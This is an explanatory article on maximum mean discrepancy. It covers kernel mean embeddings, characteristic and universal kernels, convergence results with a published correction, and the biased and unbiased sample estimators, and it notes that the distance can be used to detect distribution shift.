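# Maximum mean discrepancy: measuring the distance between two data distributions from samples, and using it to detect shift

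## What maximum mean discrepancy measures

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two probability distributions. Estimating it requires a sample from each distribution and a kernel, a function that scores how similar two data points are, but it doesn't require a model of either distribution. Statisticians use MMD to test whether two samples come from the same source. Machine-learning researchers also use it to train generative models and to detect changes in a stream of data. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó, 2026) lists further uses, including copula estimation and learning world models. MMD is also useful to anyone running a trained model, since the data the model receives in use may no longer resemble its training data.

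### Two samples, two unknown distributions

The two-sample problem is to decide whether two distributions, P and Q, differ, given only m independent draws from P and n from Q. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gives examples. When two laboratories measure gene activity in the same type of tissue, a biologist has to decide whether the measurements can be safely pooled or whether differences in procedure have affected them. Someone merging two databases may have to judge from the contents whether columns with different names, such as Wage and Salary, hold the same thing.

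People usually compare two samples by their means first, then by their variances. Both can match even when the distributions differ. For example, a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution can both have mean 0 and variance 1, but the Laplace density has a sharper peak and heavier tails. It is higher than the Gaussian density within about 0.49 of the centre and beyond about 2.34, and lower in between. Comparing fourth moments would distinguish this pair, but other pairs of distributions differ even though their fourth moments also match. When each data point has hundreds of coordinates, nobody can list in advance every summary statistic that might matter.

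Two distributions P and Q are equal exactly when every bounded continuous function has the same average under both. We could therefore define the distance between them as the largest gap between the two averages over all continuous functions with values between −1 and 1. This works when the true distributions are known, but it fails with finite samples. If the samples share no point, some continuous function equals 1 at every point of the first and −1 at every point of the second, with very narrow spikes if necessary. The gap between the sample averages is then 2 even when P and Q are the same. The search has to be limited to a smaller family of functions, such as one defined by a kernel, that is rich enough to register a real difference but too smooth to contain such spikes.

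### Kernels and the functions they generate

A kernel k takes two data points and returns a number. It must be symmetric. It must also be positive definite, which means that for any points x₁, …, xₙ and any real weights c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i, j is never negative. These conditions guarantee that there is a map φ from data points to vectors, possibly with very many entries, such that k(x, y) is the inner product ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩. The sum is then the squared length of the vector c₁φ(x₁) + … + cₙφ(xₙ), which cannot be negative.

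The survey *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with points in the plane. Let φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are now the two coordinates of x. The inner product of φ(x) and φ(y) equals ⟨x, y⟩², the square of the ordinary inner product. For x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), the ordinary inner product is 5 and its square is 25. Computing φ(x) = (1, 4, 2√2) and φ(y) = (9, 1, 3√2) first and then taking their inner product gives 9 + 4 + 12, which is also 25. Skipping the vectors saves little work here, but for some kernels they have infinitely many entries, and the inner product can only be computed without building them.

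The Gaussian kernel is of that kind:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2η²))

The bandwidth η sets how far apart two points may be and still count as similar. The score is 1 for identical points, about 0.61 for points one bandwidth apart and about 0.01 for points three bandwidths apart. The score never exceeds 1, so the kernel is bounded by K = 1.

Fixing one argument of the kernel at a point x and letting the other vary gives a function, written k(x, ·). For the Gaussian kernel, this function is a bump centred on x. The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of k consists of all weighted sums of such functions, together with the limits of sequences of these sums. The functions in this space behave like vectors, so we can add them, scale them, measure their length (the norm, ‖f‖) and take their inner products. The inner product of k(x, ·) and k(y, ·) is the kernel value, ⟨k(x, ·), k(y, ·)⟩ = k(x,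 y).

From this follows the reproducing property, on which everything else in this subject leans:

f(x) = ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩

A function's value at a point x is its inner product with k(x, ·), the bump at x. For example, if f is the weighted sum a₁k(x₁, ·) + … + aᵣk(xᵣ, ·), its inner product with k(x, ·) is a₁k(x₁, x) + … + aᵣk(xᵣ, x), which is f(x).

The property also explains why a function with a small norm is smooth. The difference f(x) − f(y) equals ⟨f, k(x, ·) − k(y, ·)⟩, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality an inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms. With a Gaussian kernel, the norm of k(x, ·) − k(y, ·) is √(2 − 2k(x, y)), which is just under 0.1 when η = 1 and the two points are 0.1 apart. A function with norm 1 can therefore change by no more than 0.1 between those points. The spikes in the failed search would have to swing from 1 to −1 across the same gap, which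 requires a norm of at least 20, so capping the norm at 1 rules them out.

### From points to whole distributions

The step from single points to distributions is to take an average. The mean embedding of P, written μ_P, is the average of the functions k(x, ·) when x follows P:

μ_P = E k(x, ·), so that μ_P(t) = E k(x, t)

The mean embedding of P is a function whose value at t is the average similarity between t and a random draw from P. *Low-Dimensional Embeddings for Gaussian Kernels on Manifolds* (2026) describes it geometrically: each data point becomes a vector in the RKHS, and the mean embedding is the "centroid" of those vectors. In *A Dictionary of Closed-Form Kernel Mean Embeddings*, Briol, Gessner and colleagues (2025) collect the cases where the function has an exact formula. For the standard Gaussian N(0, 1) and a Gaussian kernel with η = 1, it is 0.707·exp(−t²/4), a bell curve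 wider than the original density because the kernel spreads each draw over nearby values.

What the reproducing property does for points, the mean embedding does for averages. For any f in the RKHS,

E f(x) = E ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩ = ⟨f, E k(x, ·)⟩ = ⟨f, μ_P⟩

The middle step moves the average inside the inner product. This is valid when the average of √k(x, x) is finite, which is always true for a bounded kernel. The average of any function in the RKHS is therefore its inner product with a single element of the space, and that element is the same for every function.

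The kernel determines how much information about P the embedding μ_P keeps. Muandet and colleagues start with the product kernel k(x, y) = xy for numbers x and y. Its embedding is μ_P(t) = t·E x, which keeps only the mean. The kernel (xy + 1)² expands to 1 + 2xy + x²y², so its embedding is 1 + 2t·E x + t²·E x² and keeps the first two moments. The Gaussian and Laplace distributions from above have the same embedding under this kernel, so no calculation based on it can tell them apart. The Gaussian kernel always gives different distributions different embeddings. Kernels with this property are called "characteristic".

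### The definition, and two other ways to write it

MMD is the largest gap in averages that any function of norm at most 1 can produce:

MMD(P, Q) = sup (E f(x) − E f(y)), over all f in the RKHS with ‖f‖ ≤ 1

Here x follows P, y follows Q, and "sup" is the supremum, the least upper bound on the gaps. The functions with norm at most 1 form the unit ball of the RKHS. Some such limit is necessary because multiplying f by ten multiplies the gap by ten. The measure is called maximum mean discrepancy because it is the maximum, over these functions, of the discrepancy between two means.

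As it stands the definition asks for a search through an infinite family of functions. The mean embeddings make the search unnecessary. By the property just derived, E f(x) = ⟨f, μ_P⟩ and E f(y) = ⟨f, μ_Q⟩, so the gap is ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩. One vector in this expression is fixed and the other is free, with length at most 1. Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the inner product by ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖, and the bound is attained when f points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q. Hence

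MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖

The largest gap in averages equals the distance between the two centroids. Gretton and colleagues credit this result to a 2006 paper by Borgwardt and co-workers.

Squaring gives a form that one can compute. Expand the squared length as one would for ordinary vectors: ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ − 2⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩ + ⟨μ_Q, μ_Q⟩. Each embedding is an average of functions k(x, ·), and the inner product of two of these is a kernel value, so each term turns into an average of kernel values:

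MMD²(P, Q) = E k(x, x′) − 2 E k(x, y) + E k(y, y′)

where x′ is a second, independent draw from P and y′ a second draw from Q. The first term is the average similarity of two draws from P, the last is the same for Q, and the middle one compares draws across the two distributions. When P equals Q all the averages coincide and the sum is zero. When draws from the same distribution resemble each other more, on the whole, than draws from different ones, the sum is positive. No function f is left in the formula and no density of P or Q appears in it, which is why an estimate needs nothing beyond averages of k over pairs of sample points. It also applies unchanged to text strings or graphs, provided someone has defined a kernel for them.

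### The function that shows where the difference lies

A single number cannot locate a difference. The proof above, however, also identifies the function that attains the maximum. It points along μ_P − μ_Q, so up to a scaling constant it is

f*(t) = E k(x, t) − E k(y, t)

The witness function's value at t is the average similarity of t to draws from P minus its average similarity to draws from Q. It is positive where P has more probability than Q in the neighbourhood of t, and negative where Q has more. The kernel sets the size of this neighbourhood.

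Gretton and colleagues plot the witness function for the pair of distributions that comparing means and variances could not tell apart. P is Gaussian and Q is Laplace, both with mean 0 and variance 1. They estimated the function from 20,000 sample points, using a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 0.5. The curve is negative at the centre, where the Laplace density peaks, positive on either side, where the Gaussian density is larger, and negative again in the tails. Its height follows the difference between the two densities as far as the smoothness of the RKHS allows, so the sharp peak of the Laplace density appears as a rounded trough.

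The witness function can also be used to classify new points. A rule that assigns t to P if the witness is positive there and to Q if it is negative is essentially the Parzen window classifier, an old method that assigns a new point to the group it resembles more on average. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) works out this connection. MMD is therefore related to how easily a particular, rather simple classifier could tell the two samples apart.

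### A worked example

The calculation is short for two Gaussian distributions with equal spread. Let P and Q be Gaussian in d dimensions, with different means and variance σ² in every coordinate, and let the kernel be Gaussian with bandwidth η. The kernel depends only on the difference between its two arguments, and the difference between two independent Gaussian draws is also Gaussian, with variance 2σ² per coordinate. This difference has mean zero if both draws come from the same distribution, and mean Δ, the difference between the means of P and Q, if they come from different ones.

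What remains is to average a Gaussian kernel over a Gaussian distribution. Up to a constant the kernel is itself a Gaussian density, so the average is a convolution of two Gaussians, as *A Kernel Stein Test for Comparing Latent Variable Models* (2019) points out. The results are

E k(x, x′) = E k(y, y′) = (η² / (η² + 2σ²))^(d/2)

E k(x, y) = (η² / (η² + 2σ²))^(d/2) · exp(−‖Δ‖² / (2η² + 4σ²))

Put into the formula for the squared distance, they give

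MMD² = 2 (η² / (η² + 2σ²))^(d/2) · (1 − exp(−‖Δ‖² / (2η² + 4σ²)))

*Minimax Estimation of Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Radial Kernels* (Tolstikhin, Sriperumbudur and Schölkopf, 2016) uses this closed form in a proof about how accurately any method can estimate MMD.

For P = N(0, 1) and Q = N(0.5, 1) in one dimension, with η = 1, two draws from the same distribution have an average similarity of √(1/3), about 0.5774. Draws from different distributions have an average similarity of 0.5774 · exp(−0.25/6), about 0.5538. The squared MMD is 2 · 0.5774 − 2 · 0.5538, or about 0.0471, and the MMD is about 0.217. Although the shift is half a standard deviation, the average similarities differ by only 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the MMD is estimated from samples, a difference of that size has to be distinguished from the noise in the averages.

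The witness function for this pair crosses zero at 0.25, halfway between the means. When scaled to have norm 1, it has a maximum of about 0.69 near t = −1.17 and a minimum of about −0.69 near t = 1.67. The densities differ most at about −0.76 and 1.26. The witness function's extremes are farther out because the kernel smooths the difference between the densities.

The MMD can be positive even when the two distributions have the same mean. For P = N(0, 1) and Q = N(0, 4), which have standard deviations of 1 and 2, the average similarities are 0.577 within P, 0.333 within Q and 0.408 between P and Q. The squared MMD is 0.577 + 0.333 − 2 × 0.408, or about 0.094, so the MMD is about 0.307. With this kernel, doubling the standard deviation produces a larger MMD than shifting the mean by half a standard deviation.

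### MMD among other distances

MMD is the largest gap between average function values under P and Q, taken over the unit ball of an RKHS. Replacing the unit ball with another family of functions gives another distance. Statisticians call all of these distances integral probability metrics. The family of all functions with values between −1 and 1 gives the total variation distance (many textbooks halve it). Functions that equal 1 up to some threshold and 0 beyond it give the Kolmogorov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions. Functions whose values at any two points differ by at most the distance between those points give the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance, which is also the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn P into Q. Muandet and colleagues describe the choice of family as a trade-off, because a larger family separates more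 distributions but gives a distance that is harder to estimate.

Two point masses 0.01 apart show how much the choice of distance matters. Their total variation distance is 2, the maximum, and stays at 2 until they coincide. Their Wasserstein distance is 0.01, and their MMD with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 is very nearly the same. Simon-Gabriel, Barp and colleagues (2020), in *Metrizing Weak Convergence with Maximum Mean Discrepancies*, make the same point about total variation and about the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure based on the ratio of two densities. Samples are collections of point masses, so a distance that gives nearby points the same value as distant ones is of little use for comparing samples directly.

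MMD and Wasserstein distance behave differently when P and Q are far apart. In the table, Q = N(Δ, 1) moves steadily away from P = N(0, 1), again with η = 1.

| Shift Δ | MMD | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.217 | 0.395 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.766 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 1.365 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.066 | 1.975 | 5 |

For small shifts, MMD grows almost in proportion to the shift, at about 0.44 per unit. Then it levels off, and for this pair it never passes 1.075. For a Gaussian kernel, the upper limit over all pairs of distributions is √2. Once hardly any draw from Q lies within a bandwidth or two of a draw from P, moving Q further away has almost no effect on MMD, so MMD is a poor measure of how far a distribution has moved. Its values also have no natural unit, because a different bandwidth would change every entry in its column. MMD stays below the other two columns throughout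 because functions in the unit ball of this RKHS have values between −1 and 1 and never change faster than the distance between their arguments. They therefore belong to both of the other families, and a search over fewer functions cannot find a larger gap.

The energy distance, which statisticians developed separately, is 2E|x − y| − E|x − x′| − E|y − y′|. This is the formula for squared MMD with −|x − y| as the kernel, and *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (2025) treats it this way. The kernel −|x − y| is not positive definite, but |x| + |y| − |x − y| is, and it gives the same result because the two extra terms cancel in the formula. For the running example, the energy distance is about 0.140, while the squared MMD with the Gaussian kernel is 0.0471.

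### Where the idea came from

The ideas behind maximum mean discrepancy predate its use in machine learning. Gretton and colleagues trace the general definition, a supremum of differences in averages, to work by Fortet and Mourier in 1953. Kernel embeddings of distributions go back at least to Guilbart's 1978 thesis. Guilbart asked which kernels make convergence in this distance equivalent to ordinary convergence in distribution, and constructed some that do, but did not cover the Gaussian or most other kernels now in common use. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, machine learning researchers largely overlooked the thesis and rediscovered the embeddings in the late 2000s.

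The rediscovery began in 2006, when Borgwardt and co-workers published the kernel form of the distance. Papers by Gretton, Smola and their co-workers followed in 2007. A long manuscript, *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* (2008), gathered the results and supplied most of the proofs. It was submitted to a journal in April 2008, and the journal published a much revised version, *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, in March 2012.

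## Choosing a kernel for which zero distance means equal distributions

Whether an MMD of zero means that P and Q are equal depends on the kernel. With the kernel (1 + xy)², whose mean embedding keeps only the first two moments, it means very little. For distributions on the real line, the squared distance under this kernel is

MMD² = 2(E x − E y)² + (E x² − E y²)²

*Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) derives the version for d dimensions, where mean vectors and covariance matrices replace the single numbers. Let P be the standard Gaussian N(0, 1) and let Q be a fair coin toss with the values −1 and 1. Both have mean 0 and second moment 1, so a kernel that compares only these two moments gives an MMD of exactly zero, although P spreads over the whole line and Q takes only two values. More data would not help, because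 the true distance under that kernel is zero. A Gaussian kernel with η = 1 gives average similarities of 0.577 within P, 0.568 within Q and 0.551 between them, so the MMD is about 0.209, nearly as large as for a shift of half a standard deviation.

A polynomial kernel of higher degree can still give zero distance between different distributions. The kernel (1 + xy)⁵ compares only the first five moments, so it gives zero for the standard Gaussian and a distribution on three points: 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 and −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both distributions have odd moments of 0, a second moment of 1 and a fourth moment of 3. For any n, there are n points and weights that reproduce the first 2n − 1 moments of a Gaussian, so every polynomial degree has a counterexample.

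Some kernels used in practice can give zero distance between different distributions. The Kernel Inception Distance, a score for image generators, estimates squared MMD on the features of an image-recognition network. According to *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), it typically uses a polynomial kernel. If the score's true value is zero, only a few moments of the features are guaranteed to agree, and the images may still differ in other ways.

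### The axiom that can fail

A metric must satisfy four conditions. The distance from P to itself is zero, the distance from P to Q equals the distance from Q to P, and the distance from P to Q is never more than the distance from P to any third distribution R plus the distance from R to Q. The fourth condition is that only equal distributions are at distance zero.

MMD meets the conditions on self-distance, symmetry and detours for any kernel, provided the mean embeddings exist. This is because MMD is the length of the vector μ_P − μ_Q, and lengths in an RKHS obey the same rules as lengths in ordinary space. A distance that meets these three conditions is called a pseudometric. The remaining condition, that zero distance means equal distributions, can fail, as the coin toss shows. An MMD of zero means μ_P = μ_Q, so this condition holds exactly when different distributions always have different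 embeddings, that is, when the kernel is characteristic. The constant kernel k(x, y) = 1 fails completely because it gives every distribution the same embedding.

One can check whether the kernel generates enough functions to distinguish any two different distributions, since it is impossible to check every pair one by one.

### Why a universal kernel is enough on a compact space

A continuous kernel on a compact space is universal if functions in its RKHS can approximate every continuous function on that space as closely as desired, at all points at once. A subset of Rᵈ, the space of vectors with d real coordinates, is compact if it is closed and bounded. Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 form a compact space, as do feature vectors of length 1.

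Gretton and colleagues prove that a universal kernel on a compact metric space makes MMD a metric, using an argument from a 2008 paper by Cortes and co-workers. They start by assuming that MMD(P, Q) = 0 and taking any continuous function f and any ε > 0.

1. By universality, the RKHS contains a function g with |f(t) − g(t)| ≤ ε at every point t.
2. The gap between the averages of f splits into three parts: |E f(x) − E f(y)| ≤ |E f(x) − E g(x)| + |E g(x) − E g(y)| + |E g(y) − E f(y)|.
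3. The parts that compare f with g are at most ε each, because f and g never differ by more than ε.
4. The part that compares the two averages of g is |⟨g, μ_P − μ_Q⟩|. It is zero, because μ_P = μ_Q.
5. Hence |E f(x) − E f(y)| ≤ 2ε. The left side does not depend on ε, and ε can be as small as we like, so the left side is zero.

Every continuous function therefore has the same average under P and Q, so the two distributions are equal. The norm of g may be enormous when ε is small, but this doesn't affect the proof because step 4 multiplies the norm by an MMD of exactly zero. If the MMD is small but not zero, that product can still be large.

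The Gaussian kernel passes the test, and in one dimension the reason is short. With η = 1,

exp(−(x − y)²/2) = exp(−x²/2) · exp(−y²/2) · (1 + xy + x²y²/2 + x³y³/6 + …)

Every power of xy appears with a positive coefficient, so the RKHS contains exp(−x²/2) times any polynomial. Let f be continuous on a closed interval. By Weierstrass's approximation theorem, some polynomial p stays within ε of f(x)·exp(x²/2) on that interval. Multiplying both by exp(−x²/2), which is at most 1, shows that p(x)·exp(−x²/2) stays within ε of f(x). The series for a polynomial kernel stops at a fixed power, so its RKHS contains only polynomials up to that degree, which cannot come arbitrarily close to a function such as |x|.

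Step 1 relies on compactness. On the whole real line, every function in a Gaussian RKHS tends to zero far from the origin, so its uniform distance from the constant function f = 1 is at least 1. Step 1 therefore fails even for this simple f.

### Universal and characteristic kernels on unbounded spaces

Much real data has no natural bound, so the definition of universality needs a replacement. There are several. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and Lanckriet (2010), in *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures*, set them side by side:

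- A cc-universal kernel approximates any continuous function on each compact set, taken separately.
- A c₀-universal kernel approximates, over the whole space at once, any continuous function that vanishes at infinity.
- A c_b-universal kernel approximates any bounded continuous function over the whole space. This is the most demanding notion, and the paper leaves it largely unexplored for technical reasons.

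All three agree with the original definition on a compact space, but they differ on Rᵈ, and "universal" in a paper or software manual may mean any of them.

Signed measures, which spread positive and negative weight over the space, make the relation to characteristic kernels clear. One example is P − Q, whose total weight is zero. The embedding of a signed measure is the correspondingly weighted sum or integral of the functions k(x, ·). Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that a bounded kernel whose functions vanish at infinity is c₀-universal exactly when no nonzero signed measure has the zero function as its embedding. The proof uses duality. If the RKHS cannot approximate some function, then by the Hahn–Banach theorem there is a nonzero signed measure under which every function in the RKHS integrates to zero, so that measure's embedding is zero.

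A kernel is characteristic exactly when it gives a nonzero embedding to every nonzero finite signed measure with total weight zero, because each such measure is a multiple of a difference P − Q between two distributions. A c₀-universal kernel does this for all nonzero finite signed measures, so it is characteristic. A cc-universal kernel is guaranteed to distinguish two distributions only if each lies inside a compact set.

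The converse fails because a kernel may send a measure with nonzero total weight to zero. A construction by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues gives examples on the real line, such as

k(x, y) = g(x) · g(y) · exp(−(x − y)²/2), with g(x) = x/(1 + x²)

Since g(0) = 0, every function in this RKHS is zero at the origin. A point mass at 0 therefore has the zero function as its embedding, so the kernel is not universal in any of the senses above. It is still characteristic. If P and Q have equal embeddings under k, then the signed measure P − Q, reweighted by g, has a zero embedding under the Gaussian kernel, so the reweighted measure is zero. P and Q then agree everywhere except possibly at the origin, and since each has total probability 1, they agree there too.

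On a compact space, adding 1 to a continuous characteristic kernel makes it universal. This leaves every MMD unchanged, because the added ones cancel in the formula (1 − 2 + 1 = 0). A user who only wants to compare distributions on a compact space therefore needs only a characteristic kernel.

### A check through frequencies

Many popular kernels depend only on the difference x − y. For these translation-invariant kernels there is a test that avoids approximation arguments altogether. By a theorem of Bochner, a continuous kernel of this form is a mixture of waves. A nonnegative weight Λ records how much each frequency ω contributes. Let φ_P(ω) = E exp(iω·x) be the characteristic function of P, which is its Fourier transform. (The name has nothing to do with characteristic kernels.) Then

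MMD²(P, Q) = ∫ |φ_P(ω) − φ_Q(ω)|² dΛ(ω)

MMD compares the two distributions frequency by frequency, and the kernel sets the weight of each frequency. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that a bounded, continuous, translation-invariant kernel on Rᵈ is characteristic if and only if Λ gives positive weight to every open region of frequencies. If it does and the integral is zero, the characteristic functions φ_P and φ_Q must be equal everywhere because they are continuous, and so P = Q because a characteristic function determines its distribution. If Λ gives some open region no weight, they construct two distributions that differ only at frequencies in such a region, so their MMD is zero.

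The sinc kernel sin(x − y)/(x − y) gives weight only to frequencies between −1 and 1, so its MMD is zero for distributions that differ only outside that range. For example, let Q have the density q(x) = (1 − cos x)/(πx²), and let P have the density q(x)·(1 + cos 3x). The factor 1 + cos 3x doubles the density at x = 0 and reduces it to zero near x = 1.05. But it only adds components at frequencies between 2 and 4 and between −4 and −2, where the kernel has no weight, so the MMD between P and Q is zero. The kernel is nevertheless cc-universal, so it distinguishes any two different distributions on a bounded interval.

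A kernel can be characteristic even if its weight is zero at isolated frequencies. The triangular kernel, equal to 1 − |x − y| for points less than 1 apart and to 0 otherwise, has no weight at certain single frequencies, but it is characteristic because it has some weight in every frequency interval. Every nonzero, continuous, translation-invariant kernel that is exactly zero beyond some distance is also characteristic, and such kernels save computation. Adding any continuous translation-invariant kernel to a characteristic one gives another characteristic kernel. So does multiplying the two, as long as the first is not zero everywhere.

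A characteristic kernel guarantees a positive distance between different distributions, but that distance can be very small. For the two densities just described, a Gaussian kernel with η = 1 gives an MMD of only about 0.046. A shift of half a standard deviation gave a larger MMD, 0.217, even though its total variation distance is smaller (0.395, compared with 0.637 for these densities). Replacing cos 3x with cos 6x leaves the total variation distance unchanged but reduces the MMD to about 0.0001, which is too small to detect with a sample of realistic size. The MMD falls because the Gaussian kernel gives some weight to every frequency but very little to high ones, and the bandwidth determines where the weight fades out.

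### Common kernels compared

The entries below apply to all of Rᵈ. "Universal" means c₀-universal, which implies universality on every compact subset. r is the distance ‖x − y‖, and ‖x − y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates.

| Kernel | Formula | Bounded | Universal | Characteristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | exp(−r²/(2η²)) | yes, K = 1 | yes | yes |
| Laplace | exp(−‖x − y‖₁/η) | yes, K = 1 | yes | yes |
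| Matérn (smoothness 3/2) | (1 + √3·r/η)·exp(−√3·r/η) | yes, K = 1 | yes | yes |
| Inverse multiquadric | (c² + r²)^(−β), with c, β > 0 | yes, K = c^(−2β) | yes | yes |
| Sinc (d = 1) | sin(x − y)/(x − y) | yes, K = 1 | on compact sets only | no |
| Polynomial, degree p | (1 + ⟨x, y⟩)ᵖ | no | no | no |
| Linear | ⟨x, y⟩ | no | no | no |

The Matérn kernels are a family with adjustable smoothness. At smoothness 1/2 the kernel is exp(−r/η), and as the smoothness grows it approaches the Gaussian. All members of the family have the same three entries.

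The four kernels with "yes" throughout have these properties at every bandwidth, so knowing that MMD is a metric doesn't help in choosing a bandwidth. The guarantee also applies only to the data given to the kernel. If a network maps two different inputs to the same features, no kernel on those features can separate them.

For data that take finitely many values, such as categories, a kernel is characteristic if the matrix of its values between all pairs of categories has no zero eigenvalue, so the theory of universality isn't needed. Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Steinwart and Ziegel that every compact metrizable space has at least one continuous characteristic kernel.

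### What boundedness adds

The MMD between two distributions is defined only if both have a mean embedding, which requires a finite average of √k(x, x) under each. A bounded kernel meets this condition for every distribution. For the linear kernel on the real line, √k(x, x) is |x|. The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that the average of |x| is infinite, so it has no mean embedding and its MMD to any other distribution is undefined. The kernel (1 + xy)² requires a finite second moment.

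The kernel must be bounded for the average of √k(x, x) to be finite under every distribution. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show this by constructing, for any unbounded kernel, a distribution under which the average is infinite. If √k(x, x) has no upper limit, there are points x₁, x₂, … where √k(xₙ, xₙ) exceeds n². Give each point xₙ a probability proportional to 1/√k(xₙ, xₙ). These values are smaller than 1/n², so their sum is finite and they can be scaled to sum to 1. Each point then contributes the same positive amount to the average of √k(x, x), and since there are infinitely many points, the average is infinite.

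In practice P is unknown, and no finite sample can confirm that its tails are light enough for the mean embedding to exist. With a bounded kernel, the embedding exists whatever the tails, and a few extreme values have only a limited effect on it. Moving 1% of the probability anywhere changes the embedding by at most 0.01·√2, or about 0.014, under a Gaussian kernel, whereas moving 1% by 1,000 units changes it by 10 under the linear kernel. The bound K appears again in the limits on estimation error.

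A bounded kernel is not necessarily characteristic. For example, a constant kernel is bounded but gives zero distance between any two distributions. An unbounded kernel can still give a useful distance if the distributions are restricted. Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues define MMD for an unbounded kernel only between distributions with a finite average of √k(x, x). The energy distance uses the unbounded kernel |x| + |y| − |x − y|, but among distributions with finite means it is zero only when the two are equal. Work on such kernels continues, for example in *Unbounded Characteristic and Universal Kernels* (2026).

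### When a small distance means that distributions are close

A characteristic kernel guarantees that two distributions are equal if their MMD is exactly zero. Anyone who trains a generator to lower its MMD to the data, or who takes a low MMD as a sign that two distributions are close, also assumes that the distributions approach each other as the MMD shrinks toward zero. "Approach" here usually means convergence in distribution, also called weak convergence. A sequence P₁, P₂, … converges weakly to P if the average of every bounded continuous function under Pₙ approaches its average under P as n grows.

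For a bounded continuous kernel, convergence in distribution always brings the MMD down to zero, because squared MMD consists of averages of k. The other direction is harder. Repeating the ε argument with an MMD that is small but not zero gives

|E f(xₙ) − E f(x)| ≤ 2ε + ‖g‖ · MMD(Pₙ, P)

where xₙ follows Pₙ and x follows P. Fix ε, and with it g. As the MMD goes to zero the right side approaches 2ε, and since ε was arbitrary the averages of f converge. On a compact space this settles the matter for universal kernels. Since adding 1 turns a continuous characteristic kernel into a universal one without changing the MMD, it settles it for characteristic kernels too. The inequality gives no common speed, however. A function f with fine detail requires a g with a large norm, and then the MMD has to be very small before the bound is of any use.

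In *Kernel Distribution Embeddings*, Simon-Gabriel and Schölkopf (2016) mistakenly claimed that on any locally compact space, including Rᵈ, a bounded kernel makes convergence in MMD equivalent to convergence in distribution if and only if it is continuous and characteristic. This holds on compact spaces but not on others. A journal published the theorem in 2018 and a correction by Simon-Gabriel, Schölkopf and two co-authors in 2023.

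The kernel built from g(x) = x/(1 + x²) is bounded, continuous and characteristic, yet its MMD can go to zero for distributions that do not converge. Let P be a point mass at 0 and Pₙ a point mass at n. The embedding of P is the zero function, so the MMD between P and Pₙ is the length of k(n, ·), which is n/(1 + n²). It is about 0.099 for n = 10 and 0.001 for n = 1,000, and it goes to zero as n grows. Under a Gaussian kernel, the MMD between the same two point masses rises toward √2 as n grows.

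The faulty proof assumed that a limit of the sequence Pₙ was a probability distribution. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that some of the probability can escape to infinity, so the limit can have total weight below 1. They also found that a side remark in Guilbart's 1978 thesis contains a construction that contradicts the claim.

The corrected theorem covers non-compact, locally compact spaces and bounded kernels whose RKHS functions vanish at infinity. For these, convergence in MMD is equivalent to convergence in distribution if and only if the kernel is continuous and gives different embeddings to all different finite signed measures, not just to different probability distributions. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and Lanckriet had already shown in 2010 that this condition, which is again c₀-universality, is sufficient, and the corrected theorem adds that it is necessary. The Gaussian, Laplace,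 Matérn and inverse multiquadric kernels all satisfy it. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) also lists the Gaussian kernel on Rᵈ among those for which convergence of the MMD to zero implies convergence in distribution.

The correction matters most for Stein kernels, which researchers use to test whether a sample comes from a fully specified target distribution. By design, the embedding of the target is the zero function. If the functions in the RKHS also vanish at infinity, a sequence of distributions can move away from the target while the MMD falls to zero.

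Even with a Gaussian kernel, two distributions can have a small MMD without being similar, because the guarantee only concerns a sequence approaching one fixed distribution. For example, suppose two distributions are each spread evenly over their own 10,000 points, and all 20,000 points are many bandwidths apart. Their MMD is √(2/10,000), or about 0.014, even though they have no points in common.

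Convergence in distribution also does not guarantee that the averages of unbounded functions converge. If Q equals P except that one thousandth of the probability has moved a million units to the right, the MMD with a Gaussian kernel is at most 0.0014, but the mean has shifted by 1,000. If rare, very large values of a quantity would do damage, as with a cost or a loss that has no upper limit, someone monitoring the data has to track that quantity separately.

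## Computing the distance from two samples

We estimate squared MMD by replacing each of the three average similarities in its formula with an average over sample points. The two standard estimates differ only in whether the within-sample averages include each point's similarity to itself.

### The biased and unbiased estimates

Let x₁, …, xₘ be the sample from P and y₁, …, yₙ the sample from Q. The biased estimate keeps the self-similarities:

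MMD_b² = (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/(mn)) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The unbiased estimate leaves them out and divides by the number of remaining pairs:

MMD_u² = (1/(m(m−1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/(n(n−1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/(mn)) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The procedure is short:

1. Make three tables of kernel values: X against X, Y against Y, and X against Y.
2. For the biased estimate, average every entry in each table. For the unbiased one, set the diagonals of the first two tables to zero, then divide their sums by m(m−1) and n(n−1). Average the third table in full either way.
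3. Add the two within-sample averages and subtract twice the cross average.
4. Take the square root of the biased result to get an estimate of MMD. Leave the unbiased result squared.

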